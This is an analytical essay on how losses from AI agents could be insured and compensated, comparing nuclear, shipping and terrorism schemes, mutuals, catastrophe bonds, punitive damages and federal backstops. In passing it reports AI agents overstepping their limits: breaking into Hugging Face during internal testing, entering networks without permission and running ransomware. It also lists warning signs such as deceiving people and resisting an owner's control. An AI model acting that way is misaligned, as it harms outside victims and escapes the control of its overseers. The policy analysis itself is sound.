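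The evidence from terrorism insurance is similar. When the federal programme lapsed at the end of 2014, exclusions that insurers had already filed took effect automatically and made terrorism cover "effectively unavailable", according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from the Office of Senator Crapo. Crapo is one of the senators who want to extend the programme. The lapse shows that insurers were ready to withdraw at once, but it lasted less than two weeks, so it doesn't show what they would have sold if the government had ended the programme permanently. Some might have returned at higher prices, as Berkshire Hathaway's sales to airlines after 2001 suggest.

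The 1851 shipping law is harder to defend on these grounds. The clubs had about $3.1 billion of cover when the Dali hit the bridge, so the accident was insurable without a $43.7 million limit. A limit close to the available cover would still have given insurers a known maximum loss, and it would have made about 70 times as much money available to victims.

### What AI lacks

Congress could design the Price-Anderson Act for a small number of companies because nobody can run a commercial reactor without a federal licence, and the United States has only 54 sites with operating reactors. Thousands of companies deploy AI agents, and anyone can download some of the models behind them. Ships have many more owners than reactors do, but every large ship is on a register. Officials can also inspect a ship's insurance certificate when it enters a port, whereas an AI agent can enter a foreign network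 without any such inspection.

Most nuclear and shipping accidents also have physical limits. Radiation can spread across borders, as it did from Chernobyl in 1986, but a meltdown at one reactor doesn't damage the other 94 in the American scheme, so their owners can keep selling electricity and pay their retrospective premiums. A fault in an AI model could cause damage at thousands of companies in the same week. If regulators then ordered developers to switch off similar models, the developers would lose much of their income just when they had to compensate victims. Nuclear power has this problem to some extent, since all of Japan's other reactors had stopped within 14 months of the Fukushima disaster.

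Terrorism is closer to AI in this respect, because an attack can happen almost anywhere and affect many policyholders at once. The American terrorism insurance programme spreads the cost over insurers, policyholders and taxpayers, and doesn't need a list of dangerous sites. But it applies only when officials can identify what the attackers were trying to do.

Victims of a nuclear accident know which plant caused it, and the law makes the plant's owner and insurers pay claims even if a supplier was at fault. After an accident with an AI agent, the developer, the testing contractor, the deployer and the user could each blame the others.

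Investigators can often agree on the physical cause of an accident too. American investigators traced the Dali's first blackout to a loose signal wire. The ship's operator and its builder still disagree about later changes to the fuel pumps, and prosecutors have brought criminal charges over those changes. But everyone knew which ship had hit the bridge, while the owner of a damaged server may never find out whose AI agent was responsible.

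## What could pay for AI losses above the private limit?

If an AI agent does more damage than insurers have agreed to cover, the rest of the money has to come from the developer, its competitors, investors or taxpayers. Lawyers and researchers have proposed ways to collect from each of them, often borrowing from existing schemes for nuclear, shipping and terrorism losses. Several proposals depend on cover that insurers don't currently sell.

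### Capped liability and compulsory insurance

In his 2024 paper, Trout proposed special rules for developers of the most advanced models. The rules would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might identify these events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid).

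After such an event, victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. They could sue only the developer, and the law would cap the developer's liability and require insurance for it. Trout expects insurers to pool their capacity to provide this insurance, as American nuclear insurers do, and would leave strictly uninsurable losses to the government.

He thinks compulsory insurance would also correct for overconfidence. The most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium turns an uncertain future cost into a bill they have to pay this year.

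Trout would set the cap well above what a developer could pay from its own money. He also suggests that a cap much higher than, say, $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. A cap could easily meet both conditions in 2024, but Anthropic now has about $249 billion in cash and short-term investments. A $200 billion cap could therefore spare it from claims it could pay.

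The plan would fail if insurers refused to sell the compulsory cover. If the law required insurance up to a $200 billion cap, insurers would have to cover a single developer for about twice the highest estimate of their losses from Hurricane Katrina.

Trout wrote this paper as an independent researcher. He is now a research fellow at AIUC, which sells AI insurance, as he discloses in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026).

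### How much insurance can a law require?

The coverage insurers already sell would leave almost all of a catastrophe uninsured, and a law that required more than anyone sells would in effect ban the AI systems it applied to.

| Compulsory limit per developer | Could a developer buy it? | Share of a $10 billion loss | Share of a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Probably | 0.5% | 0.05% |
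| $300 million | Perhaps, since OpenAI reportedly had up to this much in 2025 | 3% | 0.3% |
| $3 billion | Shipowners can, but there is no sign that AI developers can | 30% | 3% |
| $100 billion | No | 100% | 100% |

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, accepts that no private fund could cover the worst disasters. He would require developers to insure only what he calls the "insurable layer", the harms that private capital can pay for. The policy would cover the developer's whole business for a year, so a routine model update wouldn't need a new contract. A major change, such as releasing a model for anyone to download, would require the insurer to reassess the risk.

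Weil disagrees with sceptics who say that nobody can price this cover. He argues that insurers can set a price they are willing to accept without knowing the exact probability of a disaster. If a developer can't afford that price and has to slow down, he says, the system is working as intended.

That is a good answer when premiums are high, but not when insurers refuse to provide cover. An insurer that fears one fault will affect all its customers may turn away careful and careless developers alike, and the law would then stop both.

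American nuclear law requires the owners of large reactors to buy as much liability cover as private insurers offer on reasonable terms, so the compulsory amount can rise as insurers offer more. The same rule for AI would avoid an accidental ban, because companies would not have to buy cover that insurers don't sell. Trout and colleagues think companies could buy AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, standards and risk models. For now, the rule would probably require a few hundred million dollars of cover at most.

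Even that amount would help people harmed by small firms. A start-up with $20 million in assets and $300 million of insurance could pay victims 16 times as much as without the policy. Another $300 million would add about 0.1 per cent to Anthropic's cash and short-term investments.

A law would also have to specify whether a policy from a captive insurer counts, since a developer could otherwise comply by buying coverage from its own subsidiary.

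### Developers insuring one another

If ordinary insurers won't provide enough cover, developers could form a mutual. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, September 2026) proposes one for frontier AI companies. The mutual would also enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and fund safety research. All three authors work for AIUC, which could win work from a mutual that needed its expertise. Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani co-founded AIUC, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and Kvist previously worked at Anthropic.

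Members would pay annual premiums, and the mutual would pay when one of them owed damages that its policy covered. Trout and colleagues want traditional insurers and reinsurers to take part but don't expect them to supply most of the money.

Suppose seven developers each pay $500 million a year into a mutual, and one of them causes a $10 billion loss at the end of the first year, when the mutual has $3.5 billion. If its rules let it ask members for more money after a loss, each would owe about another $930 million. Google or Anthropic could pay that, but a smaller member might not be able to. After a $1 trillion loss, each would owe about $142 billion.

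The main weakness of a mutual owned by frontier AI developers is that it would have few members. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, point to the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752. A city has thousands of houses to share the cost of a fire, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. Members would also have to let an insurer controlled by their competitors examine their accidents, and some companies might stay out to protect their secrets.

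Trout and colleagues cite Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual for American power companies, as a model for an AI mutual. It mainly covers damage to members' own plants and the cost of shutdowns, while a separate insurer covers harm to the public. The shipping clubs are a closer precedent because their main purpose is to insure members against claims from outsiders.

*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) bases a different plan on those clubs. It proposes pools for finance, health care and human resources that companies would have to join if they supply AI or use it heavily. For example, an organisation that used AI for more than 10,000 employment decisions a year might have to belong to the human resources pool.

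Victims would claim directly from the pool without proving fault, and the pool could then recover money from a member that had been negligent or broken the rules. Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools would share the next $450 million, and reinsurers would cover losses above $500 million.

This plan would greatly help a job applicant whom a faulty hiring system had rejected. It would help less after a catastrophe, because it relies on reinsurers for the layer of coverage they are least willing to sell. A fault in one popular model could also produce claims on all three pools at once, and an agent that accidentally entered a stranger's network might not belong to any of the three sectors.

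### Sending the bill to competitors

Developers might never choose to form a mutual, because each would have to pay for its rivals' mistakes. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes making them share the cost by law. The idea comes from state guaranty funds, which collect money from healthy insurers to pay the claims of a failed one.

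If a developer caused $160 billion of damage and could pay only $100 billion, the other frontier developers would owe the remaining $60 billion, divided in proportion to their risk scores. Three competitors with scores of 5, 3 and 2 would pay $30 billion, $18 billion and $12 billion. Friedman thinks developers facing such bills might form mutual insurers, as many large American law firms have done.

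He suggests estimating riskiness from a company's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. All three mostly measure size, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one unless the formula also accounted for how each company ran its tests.

Friedman's article sets no cap on what a competitor might owe. State guaranty funds usually cap what they collect from an insurer each year, often at 1 or 2 per cent of its premiums. Without a cap, one disaster could bankrupt several developers. If the third competitor in the example had only $5 billion, the victims would still be $7 billion short unless the law made the other two pay more.

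Friedman prefers that competitors pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money, so that it can't pass its losses to others while it still has cash. But a bankruptcy can take years, and it could end useful safety research or transfer the developer's technology to a worse owner. He therefore considers collecting from competitors earlier, once a judgment passes a fixed amount, and perhaps treating their payments as loans that the responsible developer must repay.

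In a 2025 post on Oxford Law Blogs, he lists two more design questions: which companies belong to the scheme and which events trigger it. Membership matters a great deal because a foreign developer could cause a disaster in the United States without having joined. American developers might then have to pay for damage caused by a company they could not influence, or the victims might get nothing.

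Shared liability also depends on a court first finding someone liable, as Friedman acknowledges. This is a serious limit because of the uncertainty over lost income and foreseeability.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply money from outside both the insurance industry and the AI industry. In their article for AI Frontiers, Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds for AI, which would work much like those for hurricanes. With invented figures and a price in the middle of their range, a three-year bond might go as follows:

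1. A developer sets up a separate company to issue the bond. Investors pay in $400 million, and the company holds it in trust in safe assets such as Treasury bills.
2. Each year the developer pays investors a coupon of 12 per cent, or $48 million, for taking the risk. If the safe assets earn 4 per cent, investors receive another $16 million.
3. If no disaster meets the bond's definition within three years, investors get their $400 million back. They have also earned $192 million.
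4. If a disaster meets the definition at the end of the second year, the trust releases the $400 million to pay claims. Investors keep the $128 million they have received so far and lose everything they put in.

Victims don't depend on the developer's finances, because the money is already in the trust. But the contract would have to direct the money to victims, or the developer's other creditors might try to claim it. Once the $400 million is gone, investors owe nothing more, even if the damage reaches $10 billion.

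Reti and Weil reached their figure of $350 million to $500 million for the first bonds by assuming that five developers would each pay about $10 million a year. They then divided the $50 million total by coupon rates of 14 and 10 per cent. Their assumption about what developers could afford is cautious, since $10 million is little more than an hour of Anthropic's revenue at its October rate. At the same coupon rates, $500 million a year would support bonds worth about $3.6 billion to $5 billion, if enough investors wanted them.

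Catastrophe bonds are an expensive way to buy cover. An insurer can use the same capital to back many policies because it doesn't expect them all to pay out at once, but a bond needs a full dollar in trust for every dollar of protection. Trout and colleagues say such bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of the cover in the cyber market. They add that someone would still have to assess the developer's risk before investors would buy the bonds.

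#### Defining the disaster

The hardest part of the contract is the trigger, the event that makes investors lose their money. Bonds for natural disasters can use public agencies' measurements of air pressure or earthquake strength, but even these don't always match the damage. In 2024 Hurricane Beryl badly damaged Jamaica, but the country's $150 million catastrophe bond paid nothing because the air pressure had not fallen far enough. The same bond paid in full after Hurricane Melissa the next year.

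Suppose an AI bond pays if an agent enters more than 1,000 computers without permission. The bond would pay the full $400 million if an agent left a harmless test file on 2,000 machines, but nothing if an agent used valid passwords to corrupt patient records at 500 hospitals. Raising the threshold to 10,000 computers would prevent the payout for the test file but make the bond less likely to cover a smaller, more destructive break-in. The developer would also have a financial interest in the count and hold many of the records needed to make it.

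A bond could instead pay when a court awards damages. That would tie the payment to real harm, but the bond might mature before the trial ended, so the trust would have to keep investors' money for longer. Many large cases also settle, so the trigger might never be met if settlements didn't count. But counting them would let a developer settle generously at the investors' expense.

A third design would pay once AI losses across the whole economy passed a set amount. Someone would have to decide which losses AI had caused. Reti and Weil warn that this trigger could also give each developer less reason to be careful, because all developers would share the cost of one company's failure.

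They suggest combining two triggers. A measurable technical failure would lock the money away, and a court's finding of liability would release it. Victims would still wait for the court, but neither the investors nor the developer could take the money back in the meantime.

The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how a complicated trigger can delay money in an emergency. The Bank sold the bonds in 2017 to help poor countries respond to outbreaks. The conditions for a payout included the number of deaths, the spread between countries and the time since an outbreak began. Covid-19 was spreading internationally by January 2020, but the scheme released its roughly $196 million only after the last condition was met in April.

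### Charging for disasters that nearly happened

Some disasters would cost more than any fund could pay. Weil cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and says an AI disaster could cost as much or more. Since no developer could pay damages that large, he argues that courts should award punitive damages earlier, when an accident does limited harm but could easily have become a catastrophe.

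Suppose a developer with $100 billion leaves out a safeguard. Each year, the omission creates a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that does $15 million of damage and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion. The developer could not pay $900 billion of the larger loss, so it can ignore $90 million a year of expected harm ($900 billion times 1 in 10,000). To make the developer bear that cost when the smaller accident happens, a court would have to add $9 billion ($90 million divided by 1 in 100) to the $15 million.

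The size of the punitive award depends almost entirely on the probability of the disaster, which nobody knows. The award would be $900 million if that probability were 1 in 100,000 and $90 billion if it were 1 in 1,000.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed a formula in 2023 that avoids this estimate. His blog post *Foom Liability* takes its name from slang for a sudden, runaway increase in an AI system's abilities. The developer would owe:

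D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed sum, and F is a multiplier greater than 1. N is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. The warning signs include the AI system improving itself, deceiving people, resisting its owner's control, and stealing property.

If the fixed sum M is $1 million and the multiplier F is 2, an accident that does $15 million of harm after three warning signs would cost the developer $128 million. With six signs, it would cost about $1 billion. Because of the fixed sum, even a harmless incident with three signs would cost $8 million. A court could apply this rule without guessing the odds of a catastrophe, but legislators would have to choose the multiplier, and raising F to 3 would increase the cost of the accident with six signs to $11.7 billion.

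Both schemes would be hard to fit into American law. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be constitutional. The $9 billion award is 600 times the actual damages. A developer might also never face such an award, because the first serious accident could be the catastrophe itself.

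A $9 billion award deters only a developer that can pay it, which is one reason to combine punitive damages with compulsory insurance. But an insurer would then have to risk billions on an accident that did $15 million of damage, and states such as California would not let it pay punitive damages. Trout and colleagues note that other scholars would limit or abolish these damages to make AI liability easier to insure. A legislature could make developers insure ordinary damages and pay punitive ones themselves, but punitive damages would still not deter small developers that couldn't pay them.

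Punitive damages would not compensate the victims of a later disaster either, because the money normally goes to whoever sued over the smaller accident. Some states already take a share of punitive awards for public use. A legislature that adopted Weil's idea could put such a share into a fund for future victims.

### A federal backstop

The government is the only body that could raise hundreds of billions of dollars within weeks and recover the money over decades. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a three-tier scheme in which the government would reinsure extreme losses. Below that, frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, and an industry pool would cover recurring losses that fell short of a catastrophe. The proposal draws on federal reinsurance in farming, health care and finance as well as nuclear power. A pool that paid routine claims every year might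 have little left when a disaster came.

CSIS prefers a structure closer to the nuclear scheme, in which the industry's pool pays only after private insurance runs out. It suggests about $500 million of private cover and a pool in the low tens of billions, and attributes these figures to Trout and colleagues. But in their discussion of backstops, Trout and colleagues use similar figures, $500 million and $13 billion, to describe nuclear power. They call the proportions in their own AI scheme illustrative.

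The table applies the figures that CSIS gives to two losses, assuming a pool of $20 billion.

| Who pays | $10 billion loss | $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers, first $500 million | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Developers' pool, next $20 billion | $9.5 billion | $20 billion |
| Federal government | Nothing | $79.5 billion |

Under the scheme, taxpayers would pay nothing for a loss the size of NotPetya but almost 80 per cent of a $100 billion disaster. Even the bottom layer is larger than the most insurance cover OpenAI reportedly had in 2025, so the pool or the government might have to help cover some losses from the first dollar.

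A federal promise to cover losses can make developers and insurers less careful. Trout and colleagues describe the terrorism programme as a subsidy and cite evidence that it has had this effect. But they argue that the government couldn't credibly refuse to help after a disaster anyway, and that by making the promise in advance it could ask for security measures and premiums in return. If the chance of the $100 billion disaster is 1 in 1,000 a year, a fair annual premium for the government's layer would be about $80 million, which frontier developers could easily afford. At 1 in 100, it would be about $800 million.

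CSIS wants Congress to specify in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. It suggests covering "a defined category of foundation model failure". Foundation models are general-purpose models that other companies build products on. A category defined by model failure could leave out attacks in which the model worked as its user intended.

*Agentic AI and the law* (Artzt and deVadoss) describes a July 2026 case that the security company Sysdig believed was the first ransomware attack carried out from start to finish by an AI agent. The agent got in through a known software flaw and unchanged passwords, then destroyed a company's database. If copies of such an agent did the same to thousands of companies, the damage could be enormous even if no model malfunctioned. Artzt and deVadoss suggest nuclear liability law as a precedent for agentic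 AI, but that law applies to a known reactor with a known owner. A backstop for attacks like this one would have to pay victims who couldn't identify anyone to sue.

### Preparing for a backstop

CSIS would delay the backstop until there was enough evidence to design it. Its other three measures wouldn't pay victims anything, but they would help insurers and Congress find out what needs covering:

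- The National Institute of Standards and Technology would run a database of AI incidents. Companies could report ordinary failures anonymously and with some legal protection, while a new law would require reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure.
- State insurance regulators and federal agencies would form a working group to map which AI losses businesses can insure. The group would also recommend how broad exclusions should be and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI.
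- Governments would license independent organisations to check AI systems against risk standards.

The last of these is an idea from Fathom, which paid for the CSIS paper. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own checkers, giving the checkers a reason to be lenient. CSIS replies that public licences and conflict-of-interest rules would limit this, and that insurers relying on the checks would still risk their own money.

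The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will grow, as it did for cyber risks. CSIS answers that if they are right, a government backstop would cost nothing because it would never pay out. That is true of the government's direct spending, but a promise to cover losses can encourage developers to take risks even if it never pays out. Abraham and Sharkey's argument is much stronger for everyday claims than for a fault that hits thousands of companies at once.

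### What governments have proposed

Hindustan Times reported in October 2026 that some industry officials had called for the US government to provide a liability backstop for AI. The same month, Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* said that liability for frontier AI development was unresolved and that the competing proposals in Congress were unlikely to advance soon.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July, could provide a starting point for compulsory cover. It would make the largest developers hire licensed organisations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Weil says the bill would have to be amended to connect these audits to insurance. The amended bill would still have to set a limit that insurers were willing to sell.

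China's government has gone further in using insurance to support new technology. According to CSIS, guidelines from March 2026 call for a national risk-reserve system to support specialised insurance in priority industries, with trials in three regions. The country's largest property and casualty insurer, which is state-controlled, has begun selling separate cover for generative AI. It covers claims over intellectual property, likenesses and damaged reputations, so it would not pay a company whose network an AI agent had shut down.

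## Does being insured make AI developers more careful?

Insurance could reduce the damage from AI agents if insurers made developers take precautions, or increase it if developers took less care because someone else would pay. These changes in behaviour could matter more than the payouts. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. A $300 million policy would pay victims an average of $3 million a year. The insurer's demands would prevent an average of $10 million of harm a year if they made the accident a tenth less likely, and carelessness caused by being insured would add the same amount if it made the accident a tenth more likely.

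### How an insurer can change conduct

An insurer can charge careless customers more, require precautions as a condition of cover, inspect customers' operations, pay for safety research, or refuse to sell a policy.

Pricing works best when the insurer can see what the customer does. In a 2021 paper, Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied an American car insurer that offered drivers a possible discount if they let a device record their driving. According to Trout's summary of the paper, the drivers who agreed were already safer than average, and became 30 per cent safer when the insurer monitored them.

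An insurer can make cover conditional on a simple rule, such as requiring a person's approval before an AI agent deletes a database. Insurers have to inspect their customers to know whether they follow such rules, and Weil credits insurers with building the inspection system behind boiler safety. He also describes how fire insurers backed a testing laboratory that opened in 1894, when electricity was new and insurers had to pay for buildings burned down in electrical fires. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark now appears on billions of products.

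Refusing coverage can be the most powerful way for insurers to influence AI developers. CSIS argues that insurers already regulate AI by excluding it from coverage, because an activity nobody will insure is effectively prohibited for many American businesses. But an exclusion for all generative AI gives a careful firm no better terms than a careless one, and it won't stop a company willing to go uninsured.

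All these methods have to overcome moral hazard. Insurers usually leave the customer to pay the first part of a loss, but the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that this shouldn't count as a benefit of insurance, because the customer is uninsured for that part. They also pointed out that competition discourages insurers from preventing losses. An insurer that pays to make a factory safer may lose the customer to a rival, which can charge less because it would be insuring a safer factory without having paid for the improvements.

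### When insurance improves care

In his December 2025 paper, Trout tried to work out when insurance reduces harm overall, compared with liability and self-interest alone. Insurance can't improve the behavior of a company that already takes the right amount of care, so he first looks for reasons a company might take too little. He finds several that could apply to frontier developers.

| Why a developer may take too little care | How insurance could help |
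|---|---|
| It couldn't pay for its worst accident | The premium charges it in advance for part of the loss |
| Its safety research would also benefit its rivals | An insurer that covers several developers gains from every accident the research prevents |
| Falling behind rivals seems a more immediate threat than an accident | The insurer can demand minimum precautions from every customer |
| One company's accident would damage the whole industry's reputation | A mutual lets companies police one another |
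| Its founders or managers overlook rare disasters | The insurer has to think about them to set a price |
| It expects the government to rescue it | Compulsory private cover makes the industry pay more of the loss first |

Suppose a safety research project costs $100 million and would save each of five developers $40 million in expected damages. No developer would pay for it alone, although together they would save $200 million. An insurer that bore all five companies' losses would gain $200 million, so it should fund the project, but one that bore only 3 per cent of those losses would gain $6 million and would not fund it.

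Trout thinks developers take less care to prevent rare disasters that hurt outsiders than to fix everyday faults. Customers stop buying a chatbot that keeps giving wrong answers, so its developer has good reason to fix it even without the threat of a lawsuit. Customers have much less reason to leave because a model might attack a stranger's network during a test. The Hugging Face breach, seven months after Trout's paper, was a fairly mild accident of this kind.

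He then asks whether insurers would try to prevent such accidents. They tend to try hardest when they cover a few large companies for large sums, and people in the industry told him that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Insurers that specialise in one industry do better than general ones. Mutuals have the best record, because the customers who would gain from fewer accidents also own the insurer. A single insurer for a whole industry wouldn't have to worry about rivals taking the customers it had made safer, which partly answers Abraham and Schwarcz.

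The effect of insurance also depends on the liability rules. Under negligence law, an insurer can save money by preventing accidents or by helping its customers escape blame for them. Trout warns that an insurer with a monopoly might even oppose better safety practices, because courts would then expect them of all its customers. He favours strict liability, which leaves less room for legal manoeuvring. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a Californian policy paper, argues that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause unless they are liable for them.

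### Fuel tanks, reactors and cars

One of the clearer tests of whether insurers prevent accidents comes from petrol stations. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) studied leaks from underground fuel tanks in Michigan, where the state stopped paying for clean-ups and owners had to buy private insurance. They compared these tanks with tanks in states that kept their public funds, and found that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20 per cent. Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks, which gave owners a reason to replace them. However, the study compared private cover with public cover, so it does not show whether insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones. For routine pollution, Shiyi Chen and colleagues (2022) found evidence that liability insurance made firms' environmental record worse.

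Nuclear power is Trout's leading example. American Nuclear Insurers, which sells liability cover to reactor owners, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on the results. But it insured Three Mile Island before the 1979 accident there.

After that accident, plant owners realised that one company's carelessness could ruin them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and grades their operators. A company must belong to INPO before it can buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer, and the inspections affect its premium. INPO also relies on peer pressure and the threat of government action. Trout describes a case in which INPO forced out a plant owner's chief executive by passing damaging information to the federal regulator.

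Trout writes that critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than 90 per cent, "in no small part thanks to insurers". The insurers' contribution is hard to separate from that of the federal regulator, which could shut plants down and tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident. Sharing the cost of accidents evidently wasn't enough to make reactor owners watch each other, because they had been liable for one another's accidents since 1975 but built a serious system of mutual oversight only after Three Mile Island.

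The owners' common interest could also lead them to keep safety problems secret. When Three Mile Island's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge. Trout reports that other plant owners then pressed the two companies to settle, and they abruptly did.

Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which tests cars and publishes ratings. Its researchers found that vehicles with its best headlight rating had 19 per cent fewer night-time single-vehicle crashes per mile than those with its worst. Trout and colleagues say the institute contributed to a 90 per cent fall in road deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Its crash ratings can explain little of that, because it began publishing them in 1995, after most of the fall had happened. The institute's earlier campaign for airbags may have helped more.

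Most crash ratings also work by helping buyers protect themselves, but the victims of a rogue agent may never have bought anything from its developer. The institute's pedestrian safety ratings are a closer parallel. Weil argues that car insurers pay for those ratings because they have to compensate people their customers hit.

Car insurance can also make roads more dangerous. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) studied changes in American states' insurance laws and found that traffic deaths rose as more drivers bought cover.

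### The record of cyber insurers

Cyber insurance is a closer parallel to AI insurance than fuel tank or car insurance is, and sceptics draw on its history. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that holding developers responsible for harm may not be the most effective way to make AI safer. They doubt that insurers would price AI cover to reward safety. Cyber premiums depend heavily on facts an insurer can easily check, such as a company's size and industry, so a firm that improves its security may not get a lower premium.

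Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods also interviewed more than 60 lawyers, insurers, investigators and others who deal with cyber attacks. They found that lawyers running the response to a breach often told technical investigators not to recommend improvements to the victim, and restricted who could see the findings. The lawyers worried that a written report could become evidence of negligence. A company could therefore pay for an investigation without learning how to prevent the next attack, and its insurer might not learn either.

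Trout accepts that this happens and thinks governments have to fix it, for example with laws that make companies disclose breaches, so that they gain less from secrecy. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) contrasts a Californian liability bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 with the law he signed a year later, which makes large AI companies report their risks and safeguards.

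Trout is more optimistic about pricing. Cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and generally require protections such as multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard practice. Insurers probably sped up its adoption, but neither Trout nor Tech Policy Press compares insured firms with similar uninsured ones. Joerg Proeve's experience also suggests that many firms set up multi-factor authentication badly.

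Trout adds that even a crude premium can discourage risky activity. If a developer's premium rises with the number of agents it runs, the developer has a reason to run fewer, although making each one safer wouldn't lower the premium. He also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya worm, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 per cent of their premiums in claims. But an insurer may make a profit by charging enough to cover its customers' carelessness, without making them more careful.

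### Developers with more money than cover

Leading AI developers have so little insurance, compared with the damage they could cause, that it can hardly make them careless. For the same reason, insurers have little influence over them. Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover would cost about 6 to 10 per cent of the limit each year, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. If safer conduct halved the premium, the developer would save at most $15 million a year, which is less than two hours of Anthropic's revenue at its October rate. No developer would delay an important model by a week to save that much. If an insurer demanded the delay as a condition of cover, the developer could go without the policy.

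Insurers also know less about AI models than the developers they insure do. Trout argues that this problem is easier to solve for AI than it was for nuclear power, because testers can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails. This works well for released models, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, which an outside tester might never have seen.

Insurers could still learn from an inspection. An inspector doesn't need to understand a model to check whether its test environment is cut off from the internet, although one visit might miss a flaw that an agent later finds. Weil argues that better containment, closer monitoring and protection against model theft would prevent both insurable accidents and much larger disasters. An insurer with only $300 million at stake could therefore help prevent a $100 billion loss, if that loss would start with the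 same failure as an insured accident.

Trout argued in 2024 that the main reason for carelessness at frontier developers was judgment-proofness, meaning that they couldn't pay for all the damage they might cause, but he has since changed his mind. He considered a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks private insurers could cover. Google and Microsoft could clearly pay it. Several start-ups couldn't, but Trout doubts that even the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks competition, overconfidence and neglected safety research matter more. Anthropic now has more than twelve times the $20 billion after its recent share sales, which strengthens his case.

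Trout concludes that a law should require a few frontier developers to insure against specific catastrophes. Each would need about $2 billion of cover or more, and the policies couldn't exclude failures of critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A developer couldn't use an insurer it owns, because that insurer wouldn't be independent enough to restrain it. Trout expects insurers to stop selling such cover somewhere above $500 million, so he would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers didn't.

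He thinks a law that required only about $100 million of broad cover from many companies would achieve little. The largest developers would meet the requirement through their own captive insurers, and other insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them.

Even under the stricter law, the price of insurance would not restrain a rich developer. At a premium of 10 per cent of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, less than Anthropic takes in each day. An insurer could restrain such a developer by refusing cover, because a developer without cover could not legally operate. A mutual would therefore have the power of a licensing authority over the companies that own it. Three Mile Island suggests that the owners might use this power to discipline a reckless member, but also that they might prefer to keep damaging evidence quiet.

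Another weakness, according to Weil, is that an insurer can lose no more than its own capital, so it may have no more reason than an auditor who charges a fee to assess the risk of the most extreme disasters accurately. He proposes requiring insurers to disclose their risk assessments, holding them liable for false ones, and keeping government oversight for risks that the premium doesn't reflect.

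### Certificates that come with a policy

Insurers have more influence over companies that need a policy to win customers. Many business customers want proof that a small AI vendor is reliable. Trout and colleagues explain that the vendor may need insurance to win a contract, and has to adopt the insurer's safeguards to get insured. For example, a company must meet the AIUC-1 standard to buy AIUC's agent cover.

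The largest developers also buy specialist policies partly to reassure investors and regulators. According to Hindustan Times, insurers market the policies this way, since even a small one means that an outsider has assessed the risk and will cover some of it. Before setting the terms, insurers often run simulations to estimate how likely a system is to make errors, which the newspaper calls a "de facto audit".

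But an insurer that sells a $50 million policy has little reason to study how the agent could cause $10 billion in damage, because it would pay at most $50 million. A customer or regulator who treats the policy as approval of the whole system would be relying on an assessment that the insurer had no need to make.

Before the financial crisis of 2008, insurers guaranteed complicated mortgage investments that they could not properly assess, which made the investments more attractive to buyers around the world. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI site, uses this history to argue that insurers should demand documentation, testing and incident plans before they offer full cover for AI. Those demands would help, but a company can produce the documents without running its agents more safely.

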